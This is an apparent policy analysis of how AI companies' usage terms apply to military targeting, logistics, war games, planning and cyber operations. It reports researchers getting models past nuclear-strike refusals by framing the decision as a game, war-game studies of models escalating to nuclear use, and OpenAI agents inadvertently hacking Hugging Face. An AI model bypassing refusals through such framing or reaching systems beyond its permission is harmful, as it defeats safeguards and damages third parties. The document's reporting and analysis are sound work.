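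The remaining test is whether a person could realistically reject the output. A reviewer needs enough time, evidence that doesn't come from the same model, and the authority to refuse without being punished for slowing the operation. One way to check for these conditions is to plant false targets in an exercise and count how many the reviewers catch. If they approve most of them, human approval is not providing much protection. A low rejection rate can't show whether the conditions hold, because it could mean either that the recommendations are good or that nobody checks them.

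The test a company needs depends on its objection. If it doesn't trust the model, it can let the model nominate targets once trials with planted errors show that reviewers catch the model's mistakes. If it doesn't want to help choose whom to kill, better review doesn't address its objection, and it should prohibit the model from proposing anyone as a target. The strongest argument against this prohibition is that the military may use a worse tool instead, and more civilians may die. A company that cares mainly about outcomes should take that argument seriously, particularly if its own tests show that its model makes fewer errors than the alternatives.

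Some critics would draw the line much earlier. IHRB's *Anthropic's line in the sand* argues that a system that helps prioritise targets, interpret surveillance data or identify threats "becomes part of the chain that leads to military action". This argument and Lucy Suchman's objection to OpenAI's policy would both rule out nearly all military intelligence work, including translating a phone call about diesel.

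Whatever cut-off the company chooses, it should make an exception for checks that can only stop a strike. A model that compared recent photographs of Minab with the old record might have detected a playground. The exception needs two limits. If the model rejects eleven of twelve buildings, it has in effect picked the twelfth as a target, so it should examine each building separately and give reasons against attacking it. Users must also not treat the absence of a warning as approval, because a model can miss a school just as an analyst can.

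### What the Red Cross test adds

The law already has a test for how directly someone contributes to fighting. Civilians are protected from attack unless, and for as long as, they take a direct part in hostilities. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published guidance on what that means. An act counts only if it meets three conditions:

- **Threshold of harm:** the act is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
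- **Direct causation:** the act causes that harm in one step, or is an integral part of a coordinated operation that does.
- **Belligerent nexus:** its specific purpose is to cause the harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other.

A civilian who radios a launcher's position to an aircraft about to attack it is taking a direct part in hostilities, while one who works in the factory that made the bomb usually isn't. The guidance treats driving ammunition to a firing position at the front as direct participation, but not driving it from a factory to a port.

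The most useful idea for an AI company is that an act can be direct if it is an integral part of an operation. The guidance counts the spotter with the radio as participating, even though the spotter doesn't fire and the pilot may decide not to. By analogy, a model that gives a waiting crew the launcher's coordinates contributes directly to the strike, so its work is targeting rather than mere analysis, even though a person makes the final decision.

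The analogy has serious limits. The ICRC wrote the guidance to settle which civilians soldiers may attack, so it had good reason to keep the category narrow. A company that defines targeting support too broadly loses some business but doesn't expose anyone to attack. The guidance is also not binding, and some military lawyers think its one-step rule is too narrow, especially for people who make improvised bombs.

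The conditions don't fit a supplier's concerns very well either. Jamming a radar can meet the threshold of harm without hurting anyone. Belligerent nexus separates acts of war from crimes such as robbery, which is little help when the customer is an army. Designing a missile usually counts as indirect participation, so a company that used this test as its only rule would let its model design missiles but not help aim them. The test is also hard to apply to deliberate targeting, because a model that nominates a building for a plan that may never be carried out isn't contributing to a specific operation, yet the same nomination during a battle would be direct participation.

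The test therefore works best for borderline intelligence requests, alongside a weapons clause. A reviewer can ask whether a particular attack is under way or planned, and whether the attackers need the requested answer to carry it out.

### One strike under the current wordings

Suppose an army thinks a missile launcher is hidden on a farm outside a village, and its staff bring eight requests to an AI model. The table shows how Anthropic's public policy, its terms for the American military as of January 2026, and OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon would probably treat each request, assuming it is lawful.

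| Request | Anthropic's public policy | Anthropic's military terms | OpenAI's Pentagon contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise 300 reports on how the missile brigade operates | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Translate a lieutenant's intercepted calls to follow his movements | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| Work out which of six barns holds the launcher | Probably barred | Probably allowed | Allowed |
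| Rank the launcher against nine other targets | Barred | Unclear | Allowed |
| Match a weapon to the barn | Barred | Unclear | Allowed |
| Draft a legal note on the expected civilian deaths | Probably barred | Unclear | Allowed |
| Approve the strike and launch the weapon with no person involved | Barred | Barred | Barred if law or policy requires a human decision |
| Compare photographs to see whether the launcher is destroyed | Unclear | Probably allowed | Allowed |

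The public policy prohibits some of the work well before anyone chooses a weapon. Its ban on tracking people without their consent covers the work on the lieutenant's calls, because the staff want to know where he is going. The weapons clause covers the ranking and the choice of weapon, since it bars operating software for weapons, "including targeting". It is less certain whether the policy bans the legal note, which could save the village but also helps to authorise an attack, and the policy bans facilitating any act of violence. The same uncertainty applies to the damage report if the army will use it to decide whether to strike again.

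The military terms expressly permitted foreign intelligence analysis, which covers most of the work of finding the launcher. According to CBS News, they also required people to make any decisions on military targets. These terms don't settle whether the model could rank targets for a person to decide on. Ranking could count as intelligence analysis or as part of using a weapon, which Anthropic's older help page said its exceptions did not allow.

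Anthropic's conduct suggests a permissive reading. Amodei listed "operational planning" among Claude's military uses, and a source told Axios in February that the company was confident the military had always complied with its policy. During the negotiations, Anthropic also offered to accept all lawful uses except mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). That offer would have allowed every request in the table except the one that removes people from the decision. Anthropic's military position thus puts the boundary near the end of the kill chain, while its public position puts it near the start.

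OpenAI's contract permits targeting support until the model takes over the decision. The company's red lines cover high-stakes automated decisions as well as autonomous weapons. A model that approved a strike could therefore break them even if a person then pressed the button, but a model that only recommended the strike would not. Whether that difference matters in practice depends on how carefully the person reads the recommendation.

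A company that wants to draw the line between intelligence and targeting could allow its model to translate, summarise and fuse reports, and to give reasons against a strike. The rule would bar the model from proposing or ranking people or places for attack, producing coordinates for a weapon, matching a weapon to a target, or advising on whether to strike again. Under this rule, the brigade summary and the lieutenant's calls count as intelligence, while ranking the launcher counts as targeting. The legal note is allowed only if it is limited to reasons against the strike.

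The case of the six barns remains difficult. One officer may want to know which barn holds the launcher so that he can bomb it, while another may want to know so that he can send a refugee convoy by a different road. The convoy needs to know only which farm to avoid, so the company could let the model name the farm but not the barn. This would withhold the detail needed to aim a guided bomb, although a pilot who knows the farm may still be able to find the barn by sight.

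## Placing logistics, planning and other support work

Airstrikes depend on support work such as fuelling aircraft, ordering spare parts, paying pilots and estimating how many bombs a base will need next month. Most company policies do not restrict this work, and blanket bans on military use, such as the one in DeepSeek's V3 licence, are unusual.

### Office work on GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform gives an idea of how many people a stricter rule would affect. It started with Google's Gemini, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reported the addition of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

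About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration began, according to James Mazol, a deputy under secretary. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, quotes him as saying in September 2026 that 1.7 million had used GenAI.mil, about 500,000 of them nearly every day. In the same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure from another official. These figures conflict because a platform can't have more users in one week than it has ever had. One count was probably out of date or covered different people.

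The Pentagon introduced the platform for back-office functions and other tasks. According to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026), staff have used it to build 100,000 agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps, and officials have used it to draft reports to Congress. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force* (Collins, 2026) describes a task force that is also streamlining workflows for the 82nd Airborne Division. The division's soldiers parachute into combat but also do paperwork such as leave forms, so knowing which unit the model supports isn't enough to tell what kind of work it is doing.

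The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over GenAI.mil, a mostly clerical platform. In autumn 2025 the two sides started discussing whether to put Claude on it. The Pentagon then told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Even a contract for office software can therefore raise questions about weapons, so companies have reason to check the terms first.

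### How far support is from harm

People usually defend support work on the grounds that it is remote from harm. Many people make decisions between a fuel forecast and a death, and some of them may decide not to attack. The work is also much the same as in civilian organisations. Haulage firms forecast their fuel needs too, and a hospital needs a staff rota whether its patients are soldiers or civilians.

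But armies can't fight without supplies. Garvey, Lwin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Contested Logistics and the "Last Unmanned Mile"* that American forces in a Pacific war couldn't count on safe access to their depots or to supply lines for munitions, spare parts, food, water and energy. Hlad (2026) reports in *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* that the Marine Corps is testing a "logistics decision engine" for use across a whole theatre of war. General Randall Reed, who runs US Transportation Command, says in DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026) that the aim is to "out-deliver the adversary in ammunition, batteries, medical supplies, and even Cheetos". He wants AI to forecast demand and to vary supply routes so that an enemy can't predict them.

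Reed's list also shows why a company would struggle to exclude only the ammunition. Ammunition and snacks may travel in the same convoy, and the routing software may process only weights, destinations and safety codes.

The Red Cross guidance on direct participation in hostilities suggests a way to judge how close support work is to the fighting. It counts a driver who takes ammunition to the front as participating directly, but not one who takes it from a factory to a port. The difference is the link to a particular operation, not the number of kilometres. A gun crew at the front is waiting for those shells, whereas at the port nobody may have decided which gun will fire them, or when. The guidance still allows the enemy to attack either lorry, because ammunition is a military objective wherever it is.

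A model that estimates how many shells an army will need next quarter resembles the driver heading for the port, while one that diverts a lorry to a battery about to run out of shells resembles the driver at the front. A company could allow the estimate and refuse the diversion, but it would need live information about the battle to tell the diversion from any other delivery.

### What happens to the time and money saved

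A model can also help an army fight by doing work that would otherwise occupy its staff. During the war with Iran, data scientists placed beside the operators in Transportation Command's operations centre built about 33 apps in the first two weeks. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes a tool that picked out diplomatic cables likely to affect the command, such as those about access to bases or permission to fly over a country. Another tool summarised the previous day's movements and delays for Reed in about 15 seconds. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, said this summary had previously taken four or five people hours.

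If five people each spent three hours on that summary, the tool saves 15 hours of work a day, or nearly two full-time jobs. If the 500,000 heaviest users of GenAI.mil each saved ten minutes a day, they would save about 83,000 hours in total, equal to an eight-hour day's work for more than 10,000 people. Some of that time could go into planning strikes, and money saved on paperwork could buy missiles.

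This objection is economically sound, but it is hard to apply only to the army. A government that saves money on school buses can also spend it on missiles, so a company that followed the argument consistently would have to refuse the education ministry. It would also have to guess how the savings are used. Transportation Command moves injured troops to hospital as well as cargo, and the officers who no longer write Reed's summary may now be arranging medical flights.

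The objection is stronger when the savings clearly stay in the war effort, as they probably did at Transportation Command. A company that opposes a particular war has good reason to refuse such work, but that opposition would be an equally good reason to refuse to build a payroll system for the same headquarters.

### A quarter more flights

Suppose an air force has 100 strike aircraft, of which 60 are fit to fly on a typical day. It uses a model to schedule maintenance, which means deciding when to inspect each aircraft, where to send the mechanics and which parts to order early. The model works only with shift rotas and parts catalogues. A few months later, 75 aircraft are fit to fly. If each flies twice a day, the air force makes 150 flights a day instead of 120, an increase of a quarter.

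The gain depends on having enough pilots, fuel and bombs. If the pilots can manage only 135 flights a day, the increase is an eighth. Even that is large compared with the gain from much of the work that a weapons rule prohibits. An engineer at the same air force might ask a model to help improve a bomb's fuze, raising the share of bombs that explode from 80% to 84%. That increases the number of working bombs per flight by a twentieth. A rule based on weapon function would prohibit helping the engineer and permit helping the scheduler, although the scheduler could add five times as much to the bombing.

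A company that simply wants to avoid adding to an army's power should find this troubling. It could instead refuse any task that would greatly increase what the army can do. That rule would at least match the company's reason for having limits.

However, nobody could apply it to a request, because the effect of the maintenance schedule depends on the supply of pilots, how badly the air force scheduled its work before, and whether there is a war. If the aircraft were transports, the same schedule would also produce a quarter more relief flights after an earthquake.

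Military medicine is another reason to doubt that contribution is the right test. The motto of the US Army's medical regiment is "To conserve fighting strength", and many of the soldiers its doctors treat go back to their units. A good field hospital may contribute more to a campaign than a new type of grenade. The Geneva Conventions still protect the hospital from attack, as long as nobody uses it to harm the enemy. States accepted that medical care helps armies and chose to protect it because doctors treat the wounded and sick.

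The most workable approach is to judge requests by the function of the work and choose customers by what the work would help them do. If a scheduling tool could help an air force fly a quarter more missions, a company that would be unhappy with that result shouldn't sell it the tool, and rewording the company's weapons clause won't solve the problem. If the company does sell the tool, it shouldn't tell its staff or the public that it has no part in the air force's wars.

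A rule about function still has to cover support tasks that turn into something else, which can happen while the user and software stay the same.

| Support work | Ordinary task | When another rule should apply |
|---|---|---|
| Ammunition | Forecast next month's demand from past use | The model chooses munitions for particular targets |
| Aircraft scheduling | Plan inspections and crew shifts | The model assigns aircraft and bombs to a strike |
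| Personnel | Handle pay, leave and recruitment | The model tracks down people who avoid conscription |
| Medical care | Manage stocks and arrange evacuation | The model decides whom to treat first without a doctor |
| Procurement | Draft tenders and check invoices | The model works out how a new weapon should perform |
| Office reports | Summarise a programme's costs and delays | The model analyses weapon tests to find a design fault |

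The conscription case belongs under a surveillance rule, and the medical case concerns reliability. Mistakes in support work can be deadly even when the work doesn't involve weapons. Reed warned that an enemy could manipulate algorithms and lead military logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence".

### War games and how models play them

In a war game, players make decisions for opposing sides in an imagined conflict. Armed forces use these games to teach officers and test plans. A game doesn't injure anyone or perform a weapon function, so a weapons rule would normally not restrict it. However, a model might give reckless advice, and officers might carry its assumptions into a real crisis.

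In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from a list of actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal, since GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games but used them in every game with a time limit.

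A larger study found less escalation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, although the models threatened to use them in 8% to 22%.

Much of the gap between 95% and 2% comes from what the researchers counted. Payne counted whole games, and the two sides together made about 31 choices in each. If a model chose nuclear use 2% of the time and each choice were independent, about 47% of games would include it at least once. The design of the games probably explains much of the rest. Payne's players were trying to win, and in some scenarios the aggressor was told that the opportunity might not come again. To imitate accidents, the software also sometimes replaced a player's choice with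 a more extreme one. This caused both cases in which GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war.

Other experiments also had mixed results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that in earlier work by Rivera and colleagues, all the models escalated at first, but peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four crisis simulations. The models' choices were close to people's in the early rounds but diverged later, and they mostly explained their choices in terms of stability and cooperation.

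These studies don't show that a headquarters with a language model is more likely to start a war. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues compared the models with people, and Payne describes his scenarios as deliberately artificial. Jensen and colleagues made their models pick from a fixed list, whereas real advisers can ask for more information or suggest talks. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time. A newer model, or a military version with its own instructions and documents, might also behave differently.

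The most useful result for a drafter is how often the models contradicted themselves. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. A company that allows its model in war games could require users to ask each important question several times and compare the answers.

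### Operational planning

Operational planning means deciding which forces will go where and when, and what they will do there. It is harder to place than a war game because real units may carry out the plan.

The same software can plan a rescue or an attack. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) describes a planning tool tested on 50 scenarios of five kinds, including humanitarian evacuation and the suppression of enemy air defences. The evacuation plans must cover security, transport and medical care, while the plans for suppressing air defences must coordinate surveillance, jamming or cyber activity, and carefully timed strikes. A company that banned planning tools would therefore rule out evacuation planning as well as strike planning.

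The company could instead restrict only the part of a plan that orders violence. The model could plan movement, supply and evacuation, and point out flaws in a plan that people had written, but it could not assign a unit to attack a force or a place. A reviewer can check this by reading the output. The division is somewhat artificial, since an invasion needs its supply plan as much as its attack orders. This is again the problem of contribution, which the company has to deal with when it chooses its customers.

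A company that allows attack planning, perhaps through a government exception, should look closely at how the customer tests the model, because a plan could score well on tactical measures and still be illegal. *WARBENCH* (2026) points out that evaluations of military planning models mostly measure tactical success, and that rewarding enemy casualties or captured territory risks repeating the mistakes of attrition warfare.

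Users can also present a real plan as a game. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when researchers asked them directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Taking part was reasonable because it was a game, but a planner could present a real attack the same way.

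The information that goes into a war game is a better sign of its purpose than the word "game". A game set in 1940 or in an invented country is almost certainly for teaching or research. If a game starts from the current positions of two real armies and produces a timetable for one of them, the company should treat it as a plan.

Defence ministries have good reasons to run games with current positions, such as checking whether their defences would hold. A company could permit this by letting the model play only the enemy. The planning tool tested on evacuations and air defences works in roughly this way, because it keeps one side's plan fixed and generates the opponent's responses. Officers could learn where their plan fails, but would have to write the next version themselves.

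## Placing cyber defence and cyber attack

Organisations often hire penetration testers to break into their networks and find weaknesses before a criminal or a foreign army does. Testers and intruders have much the same skills and tools, so an AI company can't separate cyber defence from cyber attack by listing tools.

### From finding a flaw to using it

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a piece of software should prevent, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. Suppose a model reads the code of a hospital's records system and notices that one page doesn't check whether the visitor has logged in. A defender and an attacker would make the same request and get the same answer. Their work differs in other ways:

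- **Permission:** the tester has the hospital's agreement, and the intruder doesn't.
- **Disclosure:** the tester tells whoever can repair the flaw, while the intruder keeps it secret.
- **A working exploit:** the intruder needs one. The tester may need one too, to prove that the flaw is serious or to check that the repair works.
- **A live target:** the tester can often use a copy of the system. Running an exploit against the real one can expose patients' records or stop the hospital's work, even if the tester has permission.

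Finding a flaw is different from exploiting it, but people easily confuse the two. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports a more modest account from an unnamed official who spoke to the Associated Press. According to the official, the model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours during a test with American intelligence agencies, but that didn't mean it could exploit them in that time.

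Disclosure works well only if people can repair flaws about as fast as models find them, and the number of recorded vulnerabilities surged in 2026. TechInformed reported that by April, Anthropic was crediting Mythos with finding thousands of serious vulnerabilities. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) described more than 400 in the core of a single operating system. If the maintainers repaired ten a week, they would need more than 40 weeks to repair them all. Until then, a list of the flaws compiled for defence would be just as useful to an attacker who stole it.

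### Permission as the dividing test

In 2025, Anthropic added a section to its usage policy on breaking into computers, while continuing to support searching for vulnerabilities with the owner's consent. Most of the bans in the current section apply only to work "without authorization". For example, a customer may use Claude to get past the login on a server it owns, but not on a stranger's. The section also exempts work within an authorised bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws.

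The bans on malicious code and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service until it stops working, don't mention authorisation. But their whole section has an exemption for authorised research and tool development, so a bank could probably ask for imitation ransomware to test its backups. The ban on disrupting critical infrastructure is in a different section without that exemption, so an electricity company might break the policy by testing its own network in a way that risked a blackout, even if it had authorised the test.

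Permission is a good test because a signed agreement can prove it, and nobody has to decide whether a tool is "offensive". The test's main weakness is that a model usually can't verify who owns the computer at a given address, or whether the owner has given permission.

### An export rule that covered too much

Governments once tried to define hacking tools by what they do, with poor results. During the Arab Spring, it emerged that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. In 2013, Britain and France negotiated controls on such software through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

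To count as "intrusion software" under the group's definition, a program had to be purpose-built or adapted to hide from monitoring tools or get past a device's protections. The software also had to extract data from a device, or change how a program normally runs so that it would follow outside instructions. The controls applied to products that interacted with intrusion software and to the technology for developing it, not to the software itself.

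The drafters wanted to control commercial spyware such as FinFisher. But many security products also change how other programs run, to help catch malicious ones. Just Security warned that countries would find it hard to regulate FinFisher without also regulating vulnerability information and software that updates itself.

The control on development technology caused more trouble, because researchers often need an exploit to demonstrate a flaw. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015, it indicated that sending any exploit abroad, or giving one to a foreign national, could require a licence. A researcher in Texas might have needed a licence to show a German company how to break into the company's own product. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) raised a similar worry about people who share the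 control programs of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers.

Security firms and human-rights groups both opposed the American proposal, although human-rights campaigners had pressed for controls in the first place. The department withdrew it. American negotiators failed to get narrower international wording in 2016, but in December 2017 the group agreed to several changes:

- The control on software now covered products specially designed for "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of anything specially designed to operate or communicate with it.
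- Software that carries out updates authorised by a system's owner or operator was exempt.
- The controls on technology no longer applied to vulnerability disclosure or to the response to a cyber incident.

Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who advised the American delegation, explained in The Hill that the negotiators wanted to avoid disrupting the internet's defences. They only partly fixed the problem, because the group kept the broad definition and added exceptions to it. Hinck points out that legitimate tools used for neither disclosure nor incident response still had no clear protection. The American rule didn't take effect until 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security still had to address how it applied to disclosure in its *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022).

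A company that bans "hacking tools" can expect the same complaints. It can avoid most of them if the first version of the ban allows work done with the system owner's permission and lists the exempt activities.

### How companies vet users

A model can't tell whether a user has permission to do the work they ask for, so companies check the people who use it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided risky requests into two groups. The company blocked work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, even for verified users. It also blocked work with legitimate defensive uses, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but vetted defenders could apply to have that block removed.

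Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now has three levels of access.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, analysis of malicious code, checking of vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations | 75 |
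| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, after a review with the US government | 25 |

A government team that applies for Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. An army's testers can therefore qualify to attack their own network, but not an enemy's. No access level permits physical damage, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data or devices.

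An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also said that the company was more cautious about applicants who mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass on or repurpose the capabilities. The worry is reasonable, since an exploit is easy to copy. But it means that a contractor protecting a navy's payroll system may find it harder to get access than one protecting a bank's.

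OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how vetting users changes the response to the same request. When a user asked for an exploit for a published flaw, the ordinary model refused, but the version for verified defenders wrote it. When the user asked to try the exploit on a live website, that version declined, but a more permissive one did so. Neither request mentioned permission, so the responses depended on what OpenAI had already learned about the user.

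Vetting defenders does little good if the model itself still refuses their requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had met high refusal rates from leading models. In OpenAI's own test of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its outer filters on and 2.0% with the filters adjusted for vetted defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. A contract that only switches off the filters therefore gives a customer almost no extra help with this kind of work.

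A vetted user with a clear purpose can also lose control of the model. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two OpenAI employees later explained that the agents had posted information about vulnerabilities on a message board they had created, which helped them break in. OpenAI now advises customers to isolate such work from the open internet and to specify which systems the model may access. Permission from one owner does little to protect others whose computers the model reaches by mistake.

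### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic first released Mythos much more narrowly. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a preview of the model for defensive work. Fortune (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among them. The permitted work included penetration testing, so even under this programme defensive work could involve attack techniques.

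OpenAI responded to similar risks by opening its tools to a wider group of verified users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with the roughly 40 organisations that had access to the Mythos preview. Anthropic's approach gives the makers of widely used software a head start, which helps everyone who runs that software. But a small hospital without access can't use the model to check its own programs and settings.

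The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. By October, individuals with a paid Claude plan could apply for Defense Access, which includes later Mythos models. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to limit the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first, after the model reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk.

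Anthropic also did not have the final say over who could use its models. In June the Trump administration ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and a more limited model, Fable 5. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that even parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect American ones, lost access after the White House imposed limits. Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that days later the government let Anthropic restore access for selected organisations.

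### Flaws in mathematics that nobody owns

An encryption method has no single owner who can agree to a test or install a fix. A researcher can attack the method on her own computer without anyone's permission, but if she succeeds, she could expose millions of people's messages.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies told the US government first, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the discoveries led to a recent NSA warning. Both companies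 plan to move their own systems by mid-2027 to newer encryption standards, which don't have these flaws.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them helped other researchers without helping criminals break into anything.

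For the December findings, the companies relied on careful disclosure instead of an owner's permission. Telling one government first is risky because the NSA might use the findings to read other countries' messages before those countries can change their systems. Publishing the methods would probably have been worse, since every capable attacker would have had them at once. The government also warned the public on 2 December, which gave other countries some chance to begin those changes.

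Both companies are now adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards restrict the subject of the work, regardless of who asks or what they own. In the same statement, the companies argue that people come to trust cryptography when attempts to break it fail, so they will need some way to exempt outside cryptographers.

### Whether a cyber attack on a power station uses a weapon

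Commercial security testers need the system owner's permission, which a military cannot expect to get from an enemy. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's military terms allowed offensive cyber operations but not lethal autonomous warfare, which suggests that the company considered hacking milder. It often is, because much military hacking is spying, but hacking can also wreck a power station.

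The best-known guide to how international humanitarian law applies to cyber operations is the Tallinn Manual. Jensen (2018) explains in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* that a research centre in Estonia brought together experts to write the manual, partly in response to a major cyber incident there in 2007. The manual doesn't bind states, but many of them accept its basic test, under which a cyber operation is an attack if its planners can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. The manual defines cyber weapons by the same effects, so they include code designed to burn out a power station's generator but not code that only copies the station's emails.

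States disagree about what counts as damage. The same Estonian centre, CCDCOE, collects their positions in *Attack (international humanitarian law)*. Israel counts only physical damage, while France also counts a loss of function if the enemy has to repair or reinstall something to restore it. The table applies both views to a power station during a war.

| What the operation does | Israel's view | France's view |
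|---|---|---|
| Copies the station's maintenance records | Not an attack | Not an attack |
| Stops the station for an evening, after which staff simply restart it | Not an attack | Unclear |
| Wipes the control computers, so engineers must reinstall them | Not an attack | Attack |
| Destroys a generator | Attack | Attack |
| Cuts power to a hospital, where the planners expect patients to die | Attack | Attack |

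In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours and left communication devices at substations unusable. A similar operation in wartime would probably be an attack under France's test. Under Israel's test, lawyers might argue about whether a device with ruined software is physically damaged.

An operation can be an attack and still be lawful. A power station that supplies a radar may be a legitimate target, but anyone attacking it must follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Many of those rules don't apply if the operation isn't an attack. Ireland therefore argues that "attack" must cover operations that cause a loss of function, because otherwise an army could shut down a civilian electricity or banking network without breaking essential rules that protect civilians.

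Without waiting for states to agree, an AI company can treat software meant to injure people or damage machinery as a weapon, and add a separate limit on disabling services that civilians need. Anthropic's public clause on systems "designed to deliver lethal or destructive force" arguably covers the generator case already, but it was plainly written for physical weapons.

A ban on lethal autonomous warfare also leaves unclear whether it covers cyber attacks that kill indirectly. If a model inside an enemy's electricity network decided by itself which districts to black out, and hospital patients there died, the operation would be lethal, but the customer could argue that the model attacked only a switch. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't resolve this because it excludes cyber tools. A company that objects to such operations should state in its policy that a person must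 approve each action that could stop or damage physical equipment.

### Active defence and foreign networks

Active defence covers measures that go beyond blocking an intruder. A bank might plant fake files in its own network to see who opens them, and it needs nobody else's permission to do so. It might also want to enter the server where thieves have put its stolen data and delete the copy. The bank's motive is defensive, but the server belongs to someone else, quite possibly a dentist whose computer the thieves have hijacked, and a mistake could destroy her patients' records.

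Under the permission test, the bank may use a model to plant the files but not to enter the server. American law generally sets the same limits on private companies, but the law and the test can differ when a government does the work. In 2021 the FBI obtained a court's approval to remove malicious code from hundreds of American computers whose owners had not agreed beforehand. The operation protected those owners, yet Anthropic's public rule would seem to prohibit Claude from helping with it. A company could reasonably write a narrow exception that allows a model to remove malicious code under a court order and do nothing else on the machine.

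If the computer is in another country, there may be no court with authority over it. CCDCOE's *Scenario 20* explains that states haven't agreed on when a remote operation violates another country's sovereignty, except that severely destructive ones clearly do. Germany and Costa Rica agree that breaking into a network and copying data isn't an attack under humanitarian law. France reports that most of its wartime cyber operations aren't attacks in this sense either, since they mainly gather information or jam propaganda.

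A government exception could permit a model to help agencies enter foreign networks and copy information, but prohibit it from helping to disable or damage those networks. This is more precise than allowing "offensive cyber operations", a term that covers everything from reading a general's email to destroying a dam's controls.

Spies and saboteurs need the same access, so a model that helps with spying can also make sabotage easier. An agency could use a model only to break into a foreign electricity company's network and read its files, then have its own programmers write the code that shuts down the turbines. An AI company that objects to the sabotage could allow work on the electricity company's office computers but not on the controllers that run its machinery. The agency would lose some intelligence, such as signs that an enemy was preparing its own grid for war, and might still get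 from the office computers to the turbines without the model's help.

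## Applying the rule to actual requests

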